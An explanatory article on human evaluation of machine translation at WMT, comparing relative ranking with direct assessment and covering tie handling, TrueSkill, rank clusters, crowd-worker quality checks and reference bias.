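# Direct assessment and relative ranking in the human evaluation of machine translation

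## What human evaluation of translation measures, and the two ways of asking

In human evaluation of machine translation, people called raters judge translations produced by software. Raters usually read a translation beside the source text or a human translation of it. Researchers then combine the judgements into a result for each system (the translation model or service being tested). Researchers can ask for these judgements in two ways. In relative ranking (RR), a rater orders two or more translations of the same text from best to worst. In direct assessment (DA), a rater scores one translation at a time, usually from 0 to 100.

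Much of the evidence comparing the two methods comes from WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems. WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016. Its organisers used relative ranking as their official method for about a decade and changed to direct assessment in 2017.

### One sentence, two questions

In an invented example, a professional translates the French sentence "Le musée est fermé le lundi, sauf les jours fériés" as "The museum is closed on Mondays, except on public holidays." Raters use this human version, called the reference translation, as a guide to the meaning. Three systems translate the same sentence, and one rater answers both questions about their translations.

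| System | Translation | Rank | Score (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The museum is closed on Mondays, apart from public holidays. | 1 | 95 |
| B | The museum is closed the Monday, except the public holidays. | 2 | 70 |
| C | The museum is closed on Mondays and on public holidays. | 3 | 30 |

The ranking contains only three comparisons: A is better than B, A is better than C, and B is better than C. A rater could have produced the same order whether they thought all three translations were nearly perfect or useless. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) warn in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that such comparisons show only relative ability and give no basis for inferring absolute quality.

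The scores also give the order, along with the gaps between translations (25 points between A and B, 40 between B and C) and a level, since A is close to the top of the scale. The gaps and the level may depend on the rater, as a stricter one might have given the same translations 75, 40 and 5. In DA the rater also sees A, B and C separately, among translations of other sentences, so the three scores are comparable only if the rater applies the same standard each time.

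In measurement theory, an ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences between scores represent equal differences in what is measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 15 is the same size as the rise from 15 to 20. In writing on translation, an absolute scale is one where a score's meaning doesn't depend on what else is being compared, just as forty correct answers on a driving theory test mean the same thing whoever else took it that day.

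Ranks are ordinal. Using a slider from 0 to 100 does not make ratings interval or absolute, although the scale looks like both. A rater may well treat the step from 90 to 95 as larger than the step from 40 to 45.

### Adequacy and fluency

Adequacy is how much of the meaning a translation conveys, and fluency is how natural it is in the target language. Translation B is adequate but not fluent, because it conveys the right meaning in clumsy English. Translation C is in good English but gives the wrong opening hours, so it is fluent but not adequate. Which is better depends on the reader. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) contrasts someone who only wants the gist of a foreign news article with a student learning how to translate one, who also needs natural sentences.

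In the 2016 ranking task, a rater saw the source sentence, the reference and up to five anonymous translations in random order, and ranked the translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Raters decided for themselves how to weigh clumsy wording against a mistake. The direct assessment (DA) trial measured adequacy and fluency separately. For adequacy, raters saw the reference and one translation, without the source, and marked on a slider how adequately the translation expressed the reference's meaning. For fluency, they saw only the translation. The organisers treated adequacy as the main result and used fluency to break ties, reasoning that a system can score highly for fluency without conveying what the source means.

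Leaving out the source lets people who know only one of the two languages judge the translations. It also makes the scores depend on the reference. If the professional had misread "sauf", C might have scored 95 and A 30.

### What happens in a WMT campaign

Each year the organisers release a set of new texts, research groups and companies return translations of them, and raters judge a sample. The first campaign used text from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Later campaigns used news, and from 2009 the organisers collected and translated new articles every year. A segment, the unit a rater judges at one time, was then a single sentence. In the 2016 ranking task, no sentence was longer than 30 words.

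By 2025 a segment had grown to a paragraph or more, often about 100 words, inside a whole document, and the texts included fiction, social media threads and speech from videos. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added the other 24, which were large language models and online translation services.

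Two of their design choices affect what that year's scores measure. For news, speech and social media, they used a model that predicts translation difficulty to select the hardest documents, so the average scores reflect performance on deliberately hard text. Raters judged speech translations against the original video, while participants also received an automatic transcript. A system that accurately translated an error in the transcript lost points, which is probably why speech had the lowest scores.

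The raters have changed as well. In 2016 the participants themselves, from 33 research groups, made the ranking judgements, while the DA trial used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2025 the raters were paid and mostly specialists: professional translators, linguists, students at Charles University in Prague, and experienced workers on the Toloka platform. The number of raters varied widely by language pair, with forty for English–Japanese and only one for English–Czech.

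### Why people do the judging

An automatic metric is a program that scores translations without a rater. BLEU, the most familiar, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. For the museum sentence, a simpler metric that counts the words matching the reference in the same position gives C nine out of ten, A eight and B seven. C comes first even though it is the only translation with the wrong meaning.

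Real metrics are much better than this, but they have ranked some systems wrongly. In 2016 rule-based systems had far lower BLEU scores than their results in the human evaluation would suggest. One of them, from the company PROMT, tied in the human ranking for English–German with entries from the University of Cambridge and two online services.

Modern metrics are neural networks that imitate human scores, and a team can design its system to score well on them. Before the 2025 human results were ready, the organisers released an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that it might favour systems that generate several candidates and pick one automatically, and that the human ranking would supersede it. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but the human raters placed it well below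 the best systems. WMT (2026) decided not to publish preliminary automatic results for the next campaign.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed case. The team had seven models translate each document of the 2026 test set and used metrics to choose among the translations. Their first selector picked text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. They fixed that before entering the translations in the campaign, but the human scores revealed another failure. Google's TranslateGemma had the best average of the seven models on MetricX, the metric used for selection, yet human raters gave the documents chosen from it 54.1 out of 100 on average, against 80.9 for those chosen from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were different documents, but difficulty doesn't seem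 to explain the gap, because Gemini's own competing entry scored almost the same on the segments where the selector had kept a smaller open model as on those where it had kept a leading commercial one.

WMT therefore uses human judgements both to rank the systems officially and to provide the standard against which researchers test the metrics. Researchers test the metrics at two levels. A segment-level result covers one segment, such as C's score of 30 for the museum sentence. A system-level result covers everything that raters judged from one system, such as an average of 71 over the whole test set.

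At segment level, WMT for years counted pairs of translations on which metric and rater agreed (concordant) or disagreed (discordant):

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

The word-matching metric agrees with the rater that A beats B but disagrees about the two pairs that involve C, so τ = (1 − 2) / (1 + 2), or −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1. At system level, the organisers first used Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and so suits ordinal data. In 2013 they moved to Pearson correlation, which also accounts for the distances between systems.

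A system's score and rank can depend on how its segment scores are averaged. Kanojia and colleagues averaged the same human scores of their own entry in two ways. When every segment counted equally, it scored 75.8 points and came thirteenth of 44 systems. When every document counted equally, it scored 67.4 and came twentieth. The entry was weakest on speech, and counting documents equally gave speech more weight because a spoken document was one segment, while a software document could have as many as 37.

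### From five-point scales to error marking

| Year | Method at WMT |
| --- | --- |
| 2006 | Separate five-point scales for adequacy and fluency |
| 2007 | The same scales, with a first trial of ranking |
| 2008–2015 | Ranking, as the only method from 2011 |
| 2016 | Ranking official, DA on trial beside it |
| 2017 | DA official |
| 2025 | ESA for most language pairs, MQM for two |
| 2026 | Contrastive evaluation based on ESA |

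WMT began with scores, switched to ranking, and later returned to scores. According to the ten-year review by Bojar and colleagues, it first dropped scores because raters used the five-point scales inconsistently, and the distributions of their scores differed so much in shape that the organisers saw no clear way to combine them. Raters also disliked the work, especially on long sentences of scrambled output. Ranking was attractive because raters had a very simple question to answer.

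The organisers also tried other methods. Raters ranked single phrases in 2007 and 2008, and in 2008 they also gave yes-or-no judgements on phrases, with very high agreement. In 2009 and 2010 one group edited the output into fluent text without seeing the source or the reference, and another group decided whether the edited sentences had the right meaning. The results did not correlate well with the rankings, and the organisers dropped the exercise to concentrate raters' effort on ranking. By 2016 they were unhappy with ranking too. Agreement among raters was fairly low, the work took an immense amount of time, and the method worked badly with large numbers of systems. They hoped direct assessment would reduce some of these problems.

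In the two current methods derived from scoring, raters first look for errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error in a translation and give it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. They don't give an overall score; a formula calculates it by adding up the errors, with more weight on worse ones. In C, an MQM rater would probably mark "and" as a major mistranslation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) applied MQM in *Experts, Errors, and Context* to ten of the best entries from WMT 2020, including human translations, in two language pairs.

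Error Span Annotation (ESA), from 2024, drops the error categories. Raters mark errors as minor or major, then score the segment from 0 to 100. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on the software WMT used for its 2026 evaluation, describes this last step as DA added on top. The WMT25 organisers expect these scores to be more robust than DA alone because raters choose them with the errors they have just marked in mind.

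Looking for errors may also narrow what the score measures. Fiction had the highest scores of any text type in 2025, which surprised the organisers. Kocmi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The stories had not gone through the difficulty filter, and raters who are looking for errors may give high marks to correct prose that has lost the author's voice.

The 2026 campaign was still based on ESA but put several translations of the same text on one screen. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had already tested this design in *Contrastive ESA*. The released data cover 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items.

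## Relative ranking: from comparisons to an order of systems

Raters in a ranking campaign compared at most five translations of one sentence at a time, and the organisers had to combine these judgements into an order of as many as 25 systems. Their method drew several criticisms between 2011 and 2014. The 2016 procedure, used in the last year that ranking was WMT's official method, includes most of the fixes.

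### Splitting a ranking into pairs

In 2016 each page of the evaluation software held three ranking tasks. For each task, the software randomly chose up to five outputs, and the rater ranked each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. Raters could skip a task only as a last resort, for example if the outputs were in the wrong language.

The organisers then split every ranking into pairs. In their 2016 findings, Bojar and colleagues illustrate this with five systems called A, B, F, H and J. The rater puts B first and H second, places A and F level behind them, and puts J last. Five outputs form ten pairs, so this ranking gives ten results:

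- B beats H, A, F and J.
- H beats A, F and J.
- A and F tie.
- A and F each beat J.

This step discards the distances between ranks. The ten results would be the same whether the rater gave A and F rank 3 or used rank 4 to mark a bigger drop after H.

Many of the systems used the same underlying technology and often produced identical sentences. If A and F produce the same sentence, the software shows it once, applies its rank to both, and adds another output in the free place. The rater still reads five texts, but the ranking covers six systems and gives fifteen pairs. Over the 2016 campaign, merging identical outputs raised the number of pairs by 75%. In 2015, the organisers had also merged outputs that differed only in punctuation, but they stopped because punctuation is part of translation quality.

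Merging also rules out a kind of error that Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) found in the 2010 data in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. Two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. One rater saw the identical translations side by side twice and gave them different ranks each time.

### Win rates and ties

The simplest way to order systems is to count how often each one wins. Until 2011, WMT used this score:

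score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A tie was therefore worth as much as a win, which helped systems that resembled their rivals. Bojar and colleagues show the effect on two English–Czech systems from 2010. CU-BOJAR, from Charles University, used the Moses toolkit, as did many other entries, and tied in about a fifth of its comparisons. PC-TRANS, a commercial system that its makers had tuned by hand over a long time, tied in only about an eighth, probably because its output was less similar to that of other systems.

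| Treatment of ties | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as wins | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Count as comparisons not won | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Left out | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The 2011 paper reports the top two rows, and the bottom row follows from them. CU-BOJAR ranks above PC-TRANS if ties count as wins, but below it if ties count against a system. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out and scoring each system by wins / (wins + losses), which puts the two almost level.

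An example from Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, shows the problem. Systems A and B are equally good. Each wins a third of the comparisons between them, and the remaining third are ties, so both score 2/3 under the old formula. B's developers then enter the same system again as C. B always ties with C, so B gets a perfect score in those comparisons and its average rises to 5/6, while A stays at 2/3. With ties left out, all three systems score 1/2.

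However, leaving out ties discards evidence. If raters nearly always judge two systems equal, that is good evidence that the systems are equal, and Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) argue in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that a ranking method should use it.

### Unequal opponents

Because the software chose systems at random, some met strong opponents more often than others did. Until 2011 the opponents included the reference translation, which the organisers had entered as a disguised system to catch raters who clicked at random. The reference won or tied 96% of its comparisons in 2010, so Bojar and colleagues suspected that systems that met it often would score lower. The correlation between how often a system met the reference and its score was −0.43 for English–German but +0.34 for Spanish–English, and only −0.11 over all language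 pairs. The organisers dropped these comparisons anyway, along with the credit for ties, as Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012) report in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*.

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, replied that the reference was only one example of an unusually strong opponent. A system could also suffer from being compared often with the best online services, or benefit from being compared often with a very poor system. An invented example with three systems and no ties shows how this can change the order.

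| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y | 20 | X wins 12, Y wins 8 |
| X and Z | 10 | X wins 9, Z wins 1 |
| Y and Z | 70 | Y wins 60, Z wins 10 |

X wins most of its comparisons with Y, and it also beats Z more often than Y does (90% of the time, compared with 86%). But X has won 21 of its 30 comparisons overall (70%), while Y has won 68 of 90 (76%). Y ranks first under wins / (wins + losses) because most of its comparisons were against Z, the weakest system.

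Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, proposed a simple correction called expected wins. It averages a system's win rates against each opponent, so every opponent has the same weight. X now scores 75%, Y 63% and Z 12%. WMT used this method in 2013.

### Cyclic preferences

Lopez went further and gave up win rates altogether. The alternative was to look for the order that conflicts least with the head-to-head results. If X beats Y and both beat Z, that order is obvious. But sometimes the results form a cycle, as with these three English–Czech systems in the 2010 figures that Bojar and colleagues reproduce (the remaining comparisons were ties):

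- CU-TECTO, from Charles University, beat the University of Edinburgh's system by 44% to 36%.
- Edinburgh's system beat the online service ONLINEB by 39% to 32%.
- ONLINEB beat CU-TECTO by 56% to 29%.

Any order of the three contradicts at least one of these results. Lopez's method chooses the order for which the contradicted results have the smallest total margin, measured in judgements. Here, that order contradicts Edinburgh's narrow win and puts ONLINEB first, CU-TECTO second and Edinburgh third. Finding such an order is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is very hard in general, but a program solved all the WMT cases in a few minutes.

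Cycles can arise by chance when there are few comparisons. CU-TECTO also beat CU-BOJAR in 2010, by 37 wins to 29 with 15 ties, although its official score was lower. Bojar and colleagues asked six people, including the main developers of both systems, to compare the two again on the same 63 sentences without knowing which was which. Three of them preferred CU-BOJAR more often, and the other three preferred CU-TECTO more often.

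A cycle can also appear when every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose the order is P, Q, R on one sentence, Q, R, P on another, and R, P, Q on a third. P beats Q on two of the three sentences, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Each system is best on a different sentence, and there is no overall order. All three win rates are 50%, so a table of win rates would show the systems as equal and hide the cycle.

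Lopez found cycles in 16 of 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011. Eight of the nine tasks without cycles compared only a few systems, which combined the output of other systems. The ninth was English–Czech in 2011, where CU-MARECEK beat every rival head to head but came third under the official score. For French–English in 2010, the official order contradicted head-to-head results with a total margin of 107 judgements, and even the best possible order contradicted results with a total margin of 61.

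Over all 25 tasks, the total was 396 for Lopez's orders, 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the version without ties. These totals measure how far the published orders were from the head-to-head results, but they aren't evidence that Lopez's orders are more accurate, since his method is designed to minimize this total.

Koehn tested the methods' accuracy in a simulation where the correct order was known. Each of 15 imaginary systems had a true quality, and the quality of its individual translations varied around that value. The simulation ranked translations five at a time and split the rankings into pairwise comparisons, as WMT did. With 10,000 comparisons, Lopez's method put 17.6% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 13% for both wins / (wins + losses) and expected wins. Lopez's method fits the observed results as closely as possible, including their random variation.

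The simulation is a limited reply to Lopez because it had no ties and, with a single true quality for every system, could not produce a genuine cycle like that of P, Q and R. But it does suggest that unequal opponents were a smaller problem in practice than in the example of X, Y and Z. Expected wins corrects for unequal opponents and wins / (wins + losses) doesn't, yet the two methods made almost the same number of errors. With random selection and thousands of comparisons, most systems meet a similar mix of opponents.

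### Estimating the strength of each system

Another approach is to estimate a latent score for each system, a strength that no rater ever gives but that would explain the wins and losses. The best-known version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If systems i and j have latent scores sᵢ and sⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A system that is 1 point ahead has about a 73% chance, and one 2 points ahead has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable.

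For X, Y and Z, the model puts X 0.41 above Y, and Y 1.79 above Z. These gaps give predicted win rates of 60% for X over Y, 86% for Y over Z and 90% for X over Z, exactly as in the table. Y's 70 comparisons with Z make the estimate of their gap more certain, but they no longer lift Y above X. The model can't represent a cycle, though, and would give P, Q and R the same score.

WMT's official rankings later used a close relative of Bradley–Terry, though never Bradley–Terry itself. Hopkins and May had proposed a similar model that also allows for ties and for disagreement among raters. In their illustration, a good system has an average quality of 0.4 and a poor one −0.6. On a particular sentence, the good system does slightly worse than usual, at 0.2, and the poor one does better than usual, at −0.3. The rater's perception adds noise, so the translations seem to be worth 0.35 and −0.42. The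 rater prefers the good system's translation because the difference, 0.77, is above a threshold of 0.5. A difference below the threshold would have been a tie.

Hopkins and May's main complaint was that researchers kept proposing ranking methods without any way of telling which was best. WMT's 2012 findings had contained five different rankings for English–German. They suggested fitting each method to some of the judgements and testing how well it predicted the rest. On the 2010 and 2011 data, their own model predicted best. On the 2012 data, from which the organisers had removed the reference translations, simple averages based on win rates did about as well.

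With the model, the English–Czech case that had worried Lopez could also be interpreted differently. CU-MARECEK, CU-BOJAR and ONLINE-B were so close in estimated strength that any order of the three was essentially arbitrary.

In 2014 WMT adopted TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted it to translation. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each system: an estimated strength and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each comparison, it raises the winner's strength and lowers the loser's:

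change in strength = (σ² / c) × v

Here σ² is the system's uncertainty, so the estimate for a system that has had many comparisons changes less. The value c combines the uncertainty of both systems with an allowance for noise, and v measures how surprising the result was. Ignoring the adjustment for ties, v is 0.80 if the two systems had equal estimates beforehand, 0.29 if the winner was ahead by c, and 1.53 if the winner was behind by c. An upset of that size therefore changes the estimates about five times as much as the expected result. A tie brings the two estimates closer together.

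On Xbox Live, recent games count for more in a player's rating because players improve. Translation systems don't change during a campaign, so Sakaguchi and colleagues chose settings that reduce the effect of the order in which judgements arrive.

They tested how well each method predicted whether a comparison from 2013 would be a win, a loss or a tie. When they used only researchers' judgements and fitted each method to 400 comparisons, TrueSkill was right 48.4% of the time and expected wins 46.0%. With 6,400 comparisons, the figures were 49.7% and 49.5%. No method based only on which two systems are being compared could have exceeded 52.5%, since the better system often produces the worse translation of a particular sentence. TrueSkill's lead with 400 comparisons may be partly because it selected its own comparisons, favouring closely matched systems, while the other methods used a random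 selection.

*Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar test that the organisers ran on the 2014 data. Expected wins was right 48.0% of the time, Hopkins and May's model 48.1% and TrueSkill 48.2%, with a ceiling of 49.2%. Expected wins and TrueSkill ranked the systems identically for eight of the ten language pairs. The organisers chose TrueSkill, and thought its main benefit was that its results varied less from sample to sample, so they could separate systems with fewer judgements.

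### Rank ranges and clusters

A list from first to last hides how uncertain each place is. Koehn therefore proposed reporting a range of ranks for each system and treating systems with overlapping ranges as tied. WMT adopted the idea in 2013. In 2016 the calculation had four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of pairs at random from the collected pairs. The same pair can come up more than once, and others will be missing.
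2. Run TrueSkill on the sample and note each system's rank.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, then discard the 25 best and 25 worst ranks of each system. The ranks that remain form its 95% range.
4. Put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster.

Statisticians call this kind of repeated sampling a bootstrap. It shows how much the ranking might have changed if the organisers had happened to collect slightly different judgements. These are the top eight of the ten German–English systems in the results that Bojar and colleagues published for 2016:

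| System | TrueSkill score | Rank range | Cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UEDIN-NMT | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| ONLINE-B | 0.25 | 2–5 | 2 |
| ONLINE-A | 0.21 | 2–5 | 2 |
| UEDIN-SYNTAX | 0.19 | 2–5 | 2 |
| KIT | 0.18 | 2–6 | 2 |
| UEDIN-PBMT | 0.04 | 5–7 | 2 |
| JHU-PBMT | 0.03 | 6–7 | 2 |
| ONLINE-G | −0.12 | 8 | 3 |

UEDIN-NMT, a neural system from the University of Edinburgh, is the clear winner. The next six systems count as tied, but the data do separate some of them. For example, ONLINE-B's rank range ends at 5 and JHU-PBMT's begins at 6. These two share a cluster only because the ranges of KIT and UEDIN-PBMT each overlap with both of theirs. A large cluster can therefore contain systems of noticeably different strength, and the rank ranges are a better guide than the cluster numbers.

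In Koehn's simulation with 10,000 pairs, a system's true rank fell outside its range 3.4% of the time, below the 5% that the method allows. The average number of clusters among the 15 systems rose from 1.8 with 10,000 pairs to 5.3 with 50,000.

The ranges computed from real judgements may still be too narrow. The bootstrap treats every pair as separate evidence, although ten or more pairs can come from one rater's reading of one sentence. That alone doesn't seem to do much harm, since Koehn's simulation also took ten pairs from each ranking. But the simulation didn't include raters with individual habits or identical outputs that share a judgement. Lopez had also pointed out that raters in the WMT data judged consecutive sentences from the same document, and that some systems may do consistently well or badly on a particular document. The simulation left this out too.

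Hopkins and May had written of a "crisis of confidence" in WMT. The organisers, Bojar and colleagues, called such claims overstated in their 2014 findings, citing that year's English–German ranking, which had 18 systems, more than any other language pair. Expected wins, Hopkins and May's model and TrueSkill ordered some systems differently, but only within the official clusters. However, the organisers had lowered the confidence level for this language pair from 95% to 90% because the usual level produced a cluster of nine systems.

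Clusters resolved much of Lopez's objection to ranking every system from first to last, but not for evaluating automatic metrics, the use that concerned Lopez most. According to the ten-year review by Bojar and colleagues, WMT still evaluated metrics against the full order, without clusters. A metric could therefore score lower for ordering two systems differently, even when the official results reported them as tied.

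## Direct assessment: from single scores to a system average

In direct assessment (DA), a system's result is the average of the scores that raters gave its translations, so there is no need to infer a latent score from wins and losses. The average is only as good as the individual scores. In WMT's 2016 trial, these came from anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, so much of the method involves deciding which workers to trust.

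### One translation per screen

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues set out the method in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* and tested it on the Spanish–English and English–Spanish systems from WMT's 2012 campaign. For adequacy, a worker sees the reference in grey and a system's translation below it in black. The worker moves a slider, which starts in the middle, to show how strongly they agree with a statement that the translation in black "adequately expresses the meaning" of the reference. The slider has marks at the quarter points but no numbers. Workers can't return to a translation once they have scored it. The screen doesn't mention machine translation, because knowing about it might prejudice them. The text is shown as an image so that a program can't easily copy it and answer automatically.

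The slider has no verbal labels along it either. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, trace this choice to medical research in which patients' ratings of their own health depended heavily on the exact wording of the labels.

If workers scored several translations on one screen, a mediocre translation would probably score lower beside an excellent one, so a system's result would depend on its opponents, as in ranking. Judging each translation alone weakens this effect but can't remove it, because workers remember the previous screens. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, quotes a passage in which the WMT organisers accepted that judges adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see. The organisers therefore gave each worker about the same number of translations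 from every system, so that any shift would affect all systems equally.

### Why the crowd needs a reference

Since workers need only one of the two languages, far more people can do the task. Ma and colleagues add that crowd workers would probably ignore the source, or use it inconsistently, if the reference were also on the screen. They argue that showing the source without the reference would make each judgement slower and harder, and that differences in how well raters knew the source language would add to the inconsistency. The simpler task also let WMT drop the 30-word sentence limit it had used for ranking.

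The crowd is much larger for some languages than for others. Six of the seven language pairs in the 2016 trial were into English, and the seventh was English–Russian. In an earlier attempt at Czech, Graham and colleagues had received so few genuine responses that they thought the crowd alone couldn't evaluate the language.

### Hidden checks

Workers judge translations in sets of 100. In the original design, 30 of these are checks that look like any other item:

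| Item | Number | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translations by the systems | 70 | – |
| Degraded copies of ten of them | 10 | Lower than the original |
| Exact repeats of another ten | 10 | About the same as the first time |
| References for a further ten | 10 | Very high |

At least 40 other items separate a translation from its degraded copy, repeat or reference. The sets are large so that each worker judges enough of these pairs for a statistical test.

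To degrade a translation for the adequacy task, Graham and colleagues deleted some of its words. Translation A of the museum sentence has ten words and would lose four, leaving something like "The museum is closed public holidays." In 2016, WMT instead replaced some of the words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference text, which might give "The museum is closed the minister told reporters public holidays."

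WMT then ran a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each worker's scores for the originals and their degraded copies. For a worker with ten such pairs, it works like this:

1. Subtract the score of each degraded copy from the score of its original.
2. Rank the ten differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest, ignoring plus and minus signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the pairs in which the degraded copy scored higher.
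4. Calculate how often a total that low would occur if the worker had no tendency to prefer either version. Keep the worker's scores if the answer is below 5%.

Suppose the worker preferred the degraded copy in two of the ten pairs, the two with the smallest score differences. The total is 1 + 2 = 3. Chance would produce a total of 3 or less only about 0.5% of the time, so the worker passes. If one of the two mistakes had been the largest difference, the total would be 1 + 10 = 11. The probability of a total of 11 or less is 5.3%, so the worker would fail despite scoring eight of the ten pairs correctly.

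Bojar and colleagues report that 735 of the 1,307 workers who judged adequacy in 2016 passed the hidden checks. Of those who passed, 717 (98%) also showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for repeated translations. Not counting the hidden checks, the organisers kept 168,000 of the 341,520 adequacy assessments (49%), ranging from 38% for Turkish–English to 57% for Romanian–English.

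Workers who failed could still be paid, because Graham and colleagues refused payment only when they were almost certain that someone was cheating, for example if a worker's average scores for references, ordinary translations and degraded copies were nearly equal. Some workers gave low scores to hidden references that were identical to the grey text above them. For Spanish–English adequacy, Graham and colleagues paid for 410 sets and could use 192. They offered $0.90 per set. Offering $1 or more attracted many more workers whose scores they had to pay for but couldn't use.

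### What passing the test means

A worker who passes tends to score damaged text lower than intact text. This is good evidence that the worker isn't clicking at random, but much weaker evidence that they can distinguish between two decent translations. A random phrase usually spoils the English as well as the meaning, so someone who ignored the reference and judged only fluency could pass. That person would also score translation C highly, because it is fluent but wrong.

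The test also becomes easier to pass as a worker completes more sets. A worker who completes ten sets has about a hundred pairs, and a slight tendency to prefer the originals may then be enough to pass. But an honest worker who has completed only one set can fail because of one bad mistake. Graham and colleagues accept that some of the workers they excluded were probably acting in good faith.

The figure of 98% for repeats is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test checks whether second scores are generally higher or lower than first scores, not whether the two scores for each translation are close. Someone who gave one translation 90 and then 20, and another 20 and then 90, would show no overall shift, and someone who clicked at random would usually pass too.

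None of these checks compares workers with each other or with an expert. Graham and colleagues wanted to allow for people who use the scale differently, so they tested only whether each worker was consistent. Passing these checks does not show that a worker judges correctly, and professional raters later contradicted the low scores that DA had given to some human translations.

### From scores to a result

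After filtering, WMT adjusts each score for how strict or lenient the rater is. It then keeps only the scores for the systems' own translations, including repeats. For each system, WMT first averages the scores for each segment, then averages the results across segments. Suppose a system has scores of 95 and 85 for one segment and 70 for another. Its average is 80, the mean of 90 and 70. Averaging all three scores together would give 83.3, because the first segment would count twice.

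Graham and colleagues compared two systems with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, as did WMT from 2018 to 2020. The test sorts the scores of both systems into one list and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain. Unlike the signed-rank test, it doesn't need paired scores, so the two systems can be scored on different segments. In the results tables that Knowles reproduced, WMT separated clusters with lines, and drew a line below a system only if that system was significantly better than every system under it. Two systems can therefore share a cluster even if one is significantly better than the other, as could also happen with ranking.

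The 2016 tie-break on fluency changed the order of some systems. For Russian–English, PROMT's rule-based system averaged 72.1 for adequacy and 63.8 for fluency, while the University of Edinburgh's neural system averaged 71.1 and 74.3. Edinburgh ranked above PROMT in the combined order because of its higher fluency score.

### Scores for single segments and documents

A system average can be reliable even if most of its individual scores are not. The 2016 systems had an average of 2,666 adequacy assessments each after filtering, enough that scores that are too high and too low largely cancel out. For a single segment, this happens only if many people judge the same translation.

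Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, therefore averaged at least 15 judgements per translation. When they collected scores for the same segments in separate runs, the averages had a correlation above 0.9. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows why so many judgements are necessary. If single scores from two raters have a correlation of r, then two independent averages of n scores should have a correlation of

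n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0.9 between averages of 15 implies that r is only about 0.38. From that value, the formula gives:

| Judgements per segment | Expected correlation between two runs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.95 |

The benefit of each extra judgement falls quickly, and the correlation reaches 0.9 at about 15 judgements. More judgements can't correct an error that most raters share, such as one caused by a bad reference.

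Document scores work similarly. Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, averaged the scores for each segment and then averaged the segments in each of 62 English–Spanish documents. Two separate runs had a correlation of 0.901 once each document had about 107 assessments. This is better evidence of consistency than the repeats, because it shows that the whole procedure gave similar results twice. But the workers had judged each segment alone, so the document scores could miss problems that only show up across sentences, such as a name translated two different ways.

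### Does the reference bias raters?

In the museum example, a misread reference would have reversed the scores of A and C. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, suspected that correct references also distort scores, because raters mark down good translations that use different wording. They asked 20 people, in four groups of five, to score the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale. Each group had a different professional reference.

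The group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One machine translation, "But all this is beyond the control of you", averaged 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Fomicheva and Specia had deliberately chosen sentences for which the similarity to the four references varied a lot, so the effect on ordinary text is probably smaller. They recommended judging translations against the source.

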